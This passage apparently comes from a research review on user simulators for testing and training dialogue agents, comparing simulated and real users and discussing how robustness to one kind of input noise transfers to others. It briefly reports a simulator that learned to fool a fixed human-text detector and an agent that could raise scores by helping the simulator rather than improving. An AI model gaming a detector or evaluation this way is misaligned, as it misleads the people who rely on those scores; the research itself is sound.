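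Naous and colleagues therefore trained a model, UserLM-8b, on the user's side of about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o summarised each user's overall goal, leaving out the details. UserLM-8b learned to write each user message from that goal and the conversation so far, and to produce an end marker where the user had left. Training started from a version of Llama 3 8B that had not been trained as an assistant, which worked better than starting from one that had. The table compares UserLM-8b with GPT-4o, which was prompted to write short messages, reveal information gradually and make occasional typos.

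| Measure | GPT-4o as user | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in opening messages, % | 74 | 95 | 94 |
| Word overlap with the stated goal, % | 7.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Ends the conversation at the right point, F1 | 1 | 64 | – |
| Detector's confidence that a human wrote it, % | 3 | 80 | 90 |
| Stays in the user's role, % | 39 | 94 | – |
| Keeps to its goal when offered something else, % | 71 | 95 | – |

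The team then had the simulators work through 65 maths and programming tasks with a GPT-4o assistant. The assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% with UserLM-8b. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, but they didn't try the tasks with people. The drop is also partly due to UserLM-8b itself, which conveyed about 76% of the task's details, compared with 85% for GPT-4o. It also added its own demands in 44% of cases, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. Some were harmless, such as an example of the expected output, but a demand to rename a function could make a correct program fail its tests.

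### The same tasks with people

Two studies from early 2026 replaced the simulator with people. *Lost in Simulation* recruited about 340 participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, who each brought four of 18 τ-bench shop tasks to a GPT-4o agent. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 451 people covered all 165 shop and airline tasks three times, giving 495 conversations with a GPT-5.2 agent. (A later paper that reuses these conversations describes the tasks as τ²-Bench.)

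In the larger study, the agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. That is the most extreme result from 31 simulators, but the 14-point gap is still far larger than the human figure's standard error of about 2 points. With each of the four models built specially to imitate people, including UserLM-8b, the agent succeeded less often than with real people. The paper attributes this to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions, which is another reason to doubt that UserLM-8b's lower scores are the realistic ones.

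The average gap in *Lost in Simulation* was smaller. The researchers chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from those the agent never completed in five simulated runs to those it always completed, so average simulated success was 50% by design. With American participants it was 45.2%. However, the averages conceal larger errors in both directions:

- On the tasks that always failed with the simulator, the agent succeeded with people 31% of the time. Some of this gap is built in, since a task that fails five times in a row might well succeed on the sixth attempt.
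- On the tasks with 60% simulated success, the agent succeeded with people only 39% of the time. Luck in the simulated runs is a less likely explanation here, though the figure rests on three tasks.

The success rate also differed between speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) and speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). A simulator that matched the first group's average would overstate the second's by about 11 percentage points.

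The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They judged the user alone responsible for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulators. An agent that learns from simulated failures may therefore get plenty of practice correcting its own mistakes but too little handling a customer's.

Making a simulator act more like a person doesn't necessarily make its results more accurate. In the 451-person study, adding the observed human habits to GPT-5-mini's prompt increased the average gap between simulated and human success from 18 points to 29. The gap was measured on 50 tasks, grouped by difficulty.

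In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) found something similar using 483 of the human conversations. They tested both the evolved personas from Persona Policies and their own method, CUE, which turns a recorded conversation into written instructions about a user's behaviour and style. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each simulator's overall success rate and the human one.

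| Model playing the user | No persona | Persona Policies | CUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 9 | 22 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 | 34 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 45 | 35 |

Persona Policies did best on one measure of human-like behaviour, partly because its developers had optimised it for the same features, but it gave less accurate success rates than a simulator with no persona. CUE clearly improved on the plain simulator only with Gemini. Even then, its F1 score for matching the outcomes of individual human conversations was 0.62, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

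### Do simulators rank agents correctly?

A simulator that gets agents' average scores wrong could still be useful if it ranked the agents correctly. Ranking matters for noisy training, where the claim is that one agent serves difficult users better than another. The studies above can't show whether simulators rank agents correctly, because each tested only one agent with people.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, did compare rankings, though for work such as building apps and designing logos. They ranked nine agents by people's reactions in about 1,000 real sessions per agent, then had six simulators replay 351 other sessions. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ:

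τ = (pairs of agents in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Nine agents make 36 pairs, and a random ranking would put 18 of them in the right order on average. The best simulator, from an earlier benchmark called SimulatorArena, put 30 in the right order (τ = 0.67). The team's own simulator, based on Claude Sonnet 5, got 26 right (τ = 0.44). MIMESIS, which Phan and colleagues used to train agents, had the lowest of the six scores for ranking agreement, although it could read only the agents' messages and not the files they produced.

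One published case suggests how a simulator can misjudge agents. A user wanted a name, logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered image files and another delivered only text prompts for making the images elsewhere, but the simulated user called both results "perfect".

The pairs of agents that simulators rank in the wrong order are probably those closest in quality. A noise-trained agent and its clean-trained counterpart often differ by only 3 or 4 points, so simulators could easily misrank them.

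### When the simulator changes the task

A simulator told to be difficult may word its request badly, but it may also make the request impossible to fulfil. Suppose the prompt makes the flight customer forgetful. When the agent asks for the date, the simulator might reply that it can't remember, choose Saturday instead, or give up. The database then contains no booking for Friday 12 June, and the test marks the agent as having failed, although no agent could have succeeded.

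Kantharuban and Mueller's analysis suggests that difficult personas make this more likely. They used a language model to help decide whether the user, the agent or the environment had caused each failure. With no persona, the share of failures attributed to the user was within 8 points of the figure for human users for GPT 5.4 Mini, and within 12 for Gemini. With Persona Policies, the gaps were 32 and 67 points respectively, presumably because the simulated users made more mistakes.

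Ordinary simulators also depart from their instructions. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family and changed only the simulator. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% across seven simulators. To check the simulators, they had a language model write four to eight criteria for each task from the customer's private instructions and mark each conversation against them.

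The most common fault was giving information too early, as when a customer opened with a name and phone number that the agent was supposed to ask for. This barely changed the agent's success rate, but successful agents made about one fewer tool call when it happened, so they completed an easier task for the same score. Departing from the goal was rarer, with 134 cases in about 2,600 conversations, and success was 51.5 points lower when it occurred. If each case was a separate conversation and caused the whole difference, these departures would lower the average score by about 2.6 points, not far below the gains that some studies report from noisy training. (The true effect may be smaller, because a failing agent can also make a simulated customer give up.)

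The agent's style affects how well a simulator keeps to its goal. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026) gave simulators long lists of bookings with fallback options. In one case, the simulator was supposed to try Monday, Tuesday and then Wednesday, but skipped from Monday to Friday. One simulator, Qwen3 235B, completed 62.8% of its workflows correctly when the assistant said only which task had succeeded or failed, and 92.8% when the assistant repeated the details of each attempt. An agent that learned to repeat details could therefore score higher by helping the simulator follow its instructions, without getting any better at interpreting unclear requests. Repeating details might also help forgetful people, but only a test with people would show how much.

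### Keeping simulators on task

One solution is to separate the user's goal from the noise. Bao and colleagues masked sentences after a cooperative simulator had written them, and Shim and colleagues tracked which details the user had given. Newer methods make the simulator itself keep a record.

Before each message, the simulator in Teja and colleagues' method writes down its current task, what it has tried, what happened and what to do next. This raised the share of workflows completed correctly from 81.0% to 93.6% for medium-sized models and from 84.6% to 97.4% for a large one. It lowered the share from 25.2% to 16.8% for the smallest model, so writing these notes helps only if the model is able to do it well.

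*ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) stores the customer's goals in a stack, a list whose top item is handled first. Before each message, the simulator can add an item, remove a finished one, change one or wait. If the agent asks for the date, for example, the simulator puts "give the date" on top of "book the flight" and removes it after answering. On shop tasks, the simulator broke a constraint in 21.7% of conversations, compared with 39% to 47% for five other methods.

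Zheng and colleagues also measured the share of the agent's successes that came from conversations in which the simulator broke a rule. It was 34% with ARGUS and 48% to 61% with the other methods. Jain and Sandhu's figure was 24%, but they used different simulators and criteria, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. Both studies suggest checking the simulator's behaviour in successful conversations as well as failed ones.

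A simulator that keeps to its goal may still sound artificial. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, trained a successor to UserLM-8b on both aims at once, using the reward

quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination).

The simulator's quality score is zero if it copies its instructions, repeats itself or takes on the assistant's role. Coverage is the share of the task's details it conveys, and termination rewards it for ending the conversation only after conveying them all. For naturalness, a second model tries to tell the simulated messages from real ones. The team retrained this detector every 25 steps because the simulator soon learned to get past a fixed detector by writing fewer, much longer messages.

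Gul and colleagues call a conversation valid if it passes the quality check, ends explicitly, covers at least 80% of the details and passes as human with at least one of three detectors. Their new model, UserLM-2.0, produced valid conversations 46% of the time, compared with 14% for the best simulator that others had released and 7% for GPT-5.6-Sol. Of the real conversations, 80% were valid. On tasks with seven details, UserLM-2.0's rate fell to 13%. The extra training also made its messages easier for two of the three detectors to recognise, so the improvement is clearer for staying on task than for sounding human. Gul and colleagues tested the model only in chat, without tools or a database.

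Checks on simulated users can miss faults. Jain and Sandhu found 54 telephone-support conversations in which the simulator skipped a required action on the phone, and 23 of them passed every criterion. Zhou and colleagues tested several checks by deliberately introducing ten faults, such as replacing the goal, removing constraints or approving broken work. Four earlier sets of measures detected at most six of the ten. The team's new set detected all ten, though they had designed it with those gaps in mind. The new set is much better at comparing large groups of conversations than at picking out faulty ones. With a threshold that accepted 5% of conversations with altered goals, constraints or personas, its best measure accepted only 10% of the sound simulated ones.

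It can also be unclear what counts as a changed goal. In another YouTube example, the real user and the simulated one both asked for ideas and then chose different topics. This counted as a major departure from the goal under Zhou and colleagues' measure. But the user had no topic in mind at the start and was responding to an agent's suggestions, so a real person might also have chosen differently in a second conversation.

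### Which kinds of noise are realistic?

In *SWE-Together* (2026), four people compared real and simulated users in coding sessions and mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of 312 judgements, close to chance. But measurements of particular habits show clear differences between simulated and real users. The table combines figures from shop and airline tasks with figures from general chatbot conversations.

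| Behaviour | People | Simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the task's details in the first message | 56% | 70–77% for two prompted assistants |
| Short messages | 29% | 1% for GPT-4o |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 7% | 15% for GPT-4o, 3% for UserLM-8b |
| Messages that convey none of the task's details | 7% | 4% for GPT-5.6-Sol, 31% for UserLM-8b |
| Polite messages | 15% | 49% for GPT-4o |

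Assistants prompted to play users imitate underspecification and impatience poorly, because they reveal too much too soon and rarely complain. UserLM-8b goes off topic far more than people do. UserLM-2.0 is closer to people in both respects. It reveals details more gradually, and only 4% of its messages contain no task details.

These differences can bias results on clarifying questions in either direction. If a simulator gives the date unprompted, the agent has no need to ask for it, so the test may not detect an agent that never asks questions. But a simulator that always has the date ready makes asking look more useful than it would be with a customer who has to go and check.

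Surface errors are easy to add to a message, but none of these studies checks whether simulated users make the same typing mistakes as people. The tests of rewriting suggested that results on artificial errors may not carry over to real messages.

No study seems to have compared simulated and real users on contradictions or false premises. The studies with people can't fill this gap because their participants were playing a role. A participant who reads on a card that they want the 8 a.m. flight hasn't forgotten a meeting in Boston and doesn't sincerely believe in a travel credit that never existed. Participants' misunderstandings are genuine, but many may come from misreading the card.

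Few trained agents have been tested with real people, and the gain in the live test of Persona Policies could be due to chance. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. For noisy training, that would mean testing the clean-trained and noise-trained agents with the same pool of customers and scoring them separately on each kind of noise.

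## Why would a fix for one kind of noise help or harm with another?

The few measurements of transfer between kinds of noise are mixed. For example, training on missing details seemed to help one model with false claims, while training on typos made another slightly worse at noticing changed facts. Four explanations could account for such results, and they make different predictions about noise that was absent from an agent's training. The table uses contradictions as the unfamiliar noise and compares each agent with one that had the same amount of clean training.

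| Explanation | Trained on typos | Trained on missing details | Trained on many kinds, but not contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared skill: several kinds of noise call for the same ability | No change | Better | Better |
| Conflicting goals: the right response to one kind is wrong for another | Worse | No change or better | Depends on the mixture |
| Narrow learning: the agent learns only the pattern it practised | No change | No change | No change |
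| Variety: many kinds together teach a strategy that one kind does not | Little change | Little change | Better |

More than one explanation may be true, and no study of dialogue agents has filled in all three columns.

### Is noticing a gap a single skill?

A booking agent needs a route, a date, a departure time and a means of payment. If it keeps a record of these, like the notes in STAGPO, checking that record could catch several kinds of noise. A missing date leaves an entry empty, "next Friday" gives it two possible values, and a contradiction gives it conflicting values. Catching a false premise also requires checking the airline's data. Practice with missing dates should therefore help with contradictions, help less with false premises and do nothing for typos.

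In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) looked for such a skill inside Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They gave the models questions about short passages and averaged each model's internal states separately for the questions the passage could answer and those it couldn't. They took the difference between the two averages as a direction for "unanswerable" and scored new questions by how far the model's state lay along it.

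The direction also identified questions that have no agreed answer, with F1 scores of 71% to 79%. Its F1 scores on questions with false premises were only 59% to 62%, which fits the idea that these need something extra. To get these results, the team had to reset the cut-off using labelled examples of the new questions. With the original cut-off, the scores were 46% to 57% for questions with no agreed answer and 36% to 46% for those with false premises.

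When the team pushed the models' states strongly along this direction, the models declined to answer 97% of the unanswerable questions, but also 95% of the answerable ones. The direction may reflect a general readiness to decline as much as an ability to spot gaps. Training that increased only this readiness could be mistaken for a fix that transfers to other kinds of noise. The rise in needless questions suggests that this happened with Zhao and colleagues' models.

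In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes trained on one kind of unanswerable question work on another. They used six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. Probes trained on maths problems with missing quantities ranked pairs from another set of such problems correctly 77% to 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Between two sets of passages that lacked the answer, the range was 77% to 90%. Transfer between maths and passages was less consistent, at 66% to 94% with one choice of layer and 38% to 94% with another. Detectors of factual errors seem to have a similar limit. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) describes earlier probes that worked across similar tasks but failed across very different ones.

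The probes trained on single questions then failed on 423 dialogues in which a user revealed a task gradually, typically signalling one or two turns too early that the agent had enough information. Probes trained on the dialogues themselves did well, but so did a classifier that used only the words in the user's messages, so it is unclear whether the models keep any internal record of what is missing.

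Kamiński and colleagues also used the dialogue probes to decide when an agent should ask a question. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| When the agent asks | Qwen3.5 9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added prompting | 76 | 60 | 51 | 81 |
| At random turns | 51 | 54 | 30 | 58 |
| When the probe detects a gap | 69 | 68 | 58 | 85 |
| Whenever a gap remains | 72 | 68 | 66 | 86 |
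| No added questions, but all user messages restated at the end | 84 | 83 | 63 | 86 |

Asking at the right moment clearly beat asking at random. But even with perfect detection, asking did much worse than restating the user's messages for two of the models, and only slightly better for the other two. The team concludes that the remaining problem is mostly how models use the answers they get. An agent could therefore learn to notice several kinds of gap and still not complete more tasks.

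Models may represent ambiguity more simply. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) identified ambiguous questions from one to three neurons in each of three models, and the same neurons worked on two datasets. However, question length may confound this result. The clear questions are rewrites with added details, so they tend to be longer, and the team averaged each neuron's activity over the whole text. A neuron that is very active only on the first word would have a lower average in a longer question, so it could separate the two sets without responding to ambiguity.

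In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of four kinds of ambiguity. One kind depends on a word's meaning, as in "John and Anna are married", which could mean they are married to each other or to other people. Pushing a model along these directions had a weak effect on its judgements of ambiguity, though the effect was larger for ambiguous sentences than for clear ones.

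The team then fine-tuned models while discouraging changes outside these directions. They hoped to make the models' confidence more accurate, because the rule for deciding when to ask depends on it. On a set of partly ambiguous questions, Llama 3.3 70B's calibration error fell from 0.54 to 0.09. It fell to 0.13 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.14 with random directions, so most of the gain had little to do with ambiguity. Nikas and colleagues warn that their directions may not represent ambiguity itself, and they did not separate ambiguity from difficulty or general uncertainty.

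None of these studies looked for an internal signal that two of the user's own statements conflict, so the idea that the shared skill extends to contradictions remains a plausible guess.

### Can learning to ignore typos teach an agent to ignore gaps?

Let x be the clean flight request and x′ an altered copy. Write π(a | x) for the probability that the agent's next action is a, where the choice is between booking and asking a question. If the alteration is only a few misspellings, the agent should act as it would on the clean request, so training should minimise

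L_same = KL(π(· | x) ‖ π(· | x′)).

If the alteration removes the date, the agent should ask, and training should minimise

L_ask = −log π(ask | x′).

Suppose the agent asks a question after 2% of clean requests. L_same is lowest when it also asks after 2% of altered ones, and L_ask is lowest when it always asks. An agent that can tell the two alterations apart can satisfy both objectives. One that cannot must compromise. If training contains λ misspelt requests for every request without a date, minimising λL_same + L_ask gives

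π(ask | x′) = (1 + 0.02λ) / (1 + λ).

When trained on equal numbers of misspelt requests and requests without a date, the agent asks 51% of the time. This falls to 12% with nine misspelt requests for every one without a date, and to 2% with misspelt requests alone.

A simple regression shows how a penalty meant for one change can weaken the response to others. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022), a model with a single weight θ predicts y as θx. Training also penalises any difference between its outputs for x and x + δ. The best weight is then

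θ = Σxᵢyᵢ / Σ(xᵢ² + δ²).

Without the penalty, the δ² term disappears. If δ is as large as a typical x, the penalty halves the weight, so the model responds half as strongly to every change in x, including those that matter. A language model has many more weights and can learn to respond to some changes and ignore others, so the penalty need not weaken its response to all of them equally.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, found the effect in language classifiers, mainly on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They altered sentences either by replacing words with synonyms, which should not change the correct answer, or by replacing a word with an opposite, such as "employers" with "employee", which usually should. The table shows, as a percentage, how often each alteration led a model to a wrong answer.

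| Training | BERT: synonyms | BERT: opposites | RoBERTa: synonyms | RoBERTa: opposites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37 | 57 | 31 | 56 |
| A2T (synonyms) | 22 | 57 | 20 | 57 |
| SAFER (synonyms) | 11 | 63 | 10 | 67 |
| Balanced (both) | 27 | 35 | 27 | 39 |

SAFER, which randomly swaps in synonyms throughout training, gave the best protection against them but made both models more likely to overlook a change of meaning. A2T protected less against synonyms and had almost no such cost. The conflict therefore seems to depend on how hard training pushes a model to ignore changes. (The figures for opposites are somewhat uncertain, because a program chose the words and some swaps may not have changed the right answer.)

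The balanced method puts both goals into one objective:

L = ordinary loss + α d(x, x_synonym) + β max(0, m − d(x, x_opposite)).

Here d is the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts. Training pulls the synonym version towards the original and pushes the opposite version away until it is at least m apart, and α and β set the strength of each effect. This made both kinds of error rarer than ordinary training did, although SAFER still did better on synonyms. Conflicting goals can therefore explain some losses, but those losses aren't inevitable if training includes changes that alter a text's meaning.

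The small losses that Gupta and colleagues found after typo training suggest the same conclusion, while Joshi and He traced the losses they found to edits that covered too few of the features that matter.

Nobody seems to have tested whether training on typos makes a dialogue agent ask fewer necessary questions, so this explanation is an inference for agents. The closest evidence comes from Bao and colleagues' masking study, where an agent trained with clear users learned not to wait for a "yes". Training on typos alone could have a similar effect, because an agent that never asks about a missing date would lose no reward during that training.

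### How narrow can robustness be?

Work on images gives stark examples of narrow learning. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained neural networks from scratch to sort distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as dogs and clocks. The networks outperformed people on the distortion they had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed at chance on uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

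Narrow learning would explain why training on one corruption fails to help with another, but not why it sometimes does harm. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that a trade-off between robustness to different kinds of noise is unavoidable in some settings. They studied adversarial noise, which an opponent chooses to cause as many errors as possible.

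In their example, the correct label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p. There are also many weak features, each with mean yη and variance 1, where η is small. Spread-out noise can shift every feature by up to 2η. Concentrated noise can change the features by a total of 2. The core of the proof is as follows:

1. Spread-out noise can move the mean of every weak feature from yη to −yη, so that these features look like those of the other class. It can leave the strong feature alone.
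2. Concentrated noise can reverse the strong feature, which takes a change of exactly 2, and leave the weak features alone.
3. Take an example with label +1 and add spread-out noise. The strong feature is +1 with probability p, and the weak features have mean −η.
4. Take an example with label −1 and add concentrated noise. The strong feature is again +1 with probability p, and the weak features again have mean −η.
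5. The two cases look identical but have opposite labels, so a classifier that is right about one is wrong about the other. The same holds with the labels reversed. The error rates under the two kinds of noise therefore add up to at least 1, and their average is at least one half.

A classifier can resist spread-out noise by relying on the strong feature, or concentrated noise by relying on the weak ones, but not both. Averaged over the two kinds of noise, no classifier can do better than one that always answers +1. Tramèr and Boneh found a milder trade-off in experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs. Training one model against several kinds of noise usually raised error by 5 to 10 percentage points compared with training a separate model for each.

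The proof holds only if the classifier has to choose a label. A dialogue agent can avoid the trade-off by asking the user what they meant, which is a minor inconvenience. Also, most customers don't choose their mistakes to defeat the agent.

Later work has made both results look less general. Chen and colleagues' balanced training reduced both kinds of error at once, and Karpukhin and colleagues made translation models more robust to real spelling errors by training them on artificial ones. Current agents also start from language models trained on a great deal of untidy text, whereas Geirhos and colleagues trained their networks from scratch. Such language models can correct many misspellings without further training, so it may matter little if training on another kind of noise doesn't help them with typos. There is less reason to assume that they will question a contradiction without further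 training.

### Why might many kinds of noise teach what one does not?

Robotics researchers often train robots in simulation using domain randomisation. They randomly vary the lighting, colours, friction and other conditions so that the real world seems like one more variation to the robot. The variations need not be realistic as long as they stop the robot from relying on features that will later change.

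An agent trained only on masked replies could succeed by asking for clarification whenever it sees the "inaudible" marker. That shortcut would fail if some users are vague and others give two dates. A better rule would be to ask unless every required detail has exactly one value, which would also cover problems the agent hadn't seen in training.

An agent may learn a separate shortcut for each kind of noise. This becomes harder as the number of kinds grows, but there is no reason to expect five or ten kinds to prevent it. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on eight kinds of image, then tested them on a kind of noise left out of training. The networks were only 11% to 14% accurate, compared with about 6% for guessing. Experiments on text had mixed results. Gupta and colleagues found no gain on an unseen kind of change, while Joshi and He found some benefit from adding types of edit.

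Studies that train agents on several kinds of difficult user have mostly tested them on the same kinds, so they don't settle whether training on more kinds of noise helps a dialogue agent handle a new one. A direct test would train agents on one, two, four or eight kinds of noise, with the same total number of dialogues each time, and test each agent on a kind it wasn't trained on. It would also vary which kinds go into the smaller sets.

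Variety seems more likely to work if different kinds of noise disturb an agent in similar ways. In AgentNoiseBench, Wang and colleagues examined this using entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probabilities over possible next words. It is zero when the model is certain. They took 50 runs across six scenarios and followed the entropy from step to step:

| Condition | Pattern of entropy |
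|---|---|
| No noise | Falls as the agent works through the task |
| User noise | Very high at the first step |
| Tool noise | High from the middle of the task to the end |

Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent given a noisy request must work out what the user wants before it can plan, while a faulty tool adds unreliable information later. If so, practice with failed tools gives an agent little experience of the uncertainty that a difficult user creates at the start. In Agent-Reflex, training on tool failures improved success with user noise no more than it improved success without that noise, which would fit this explanation.

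The team cautions that the entropy finding is a correlation and gives limited insight into causes. For instance, unusual wording could raise a model's entropy even when the request is clear. The analysis also combines all five kinds of user noise, so it can't show whether missing details and contradictions have the same effect. They may well differ, because an agent that doesn't notice the customer is busy until noon could book the 8 a.m. flight with as much certainty as if the request were clear.
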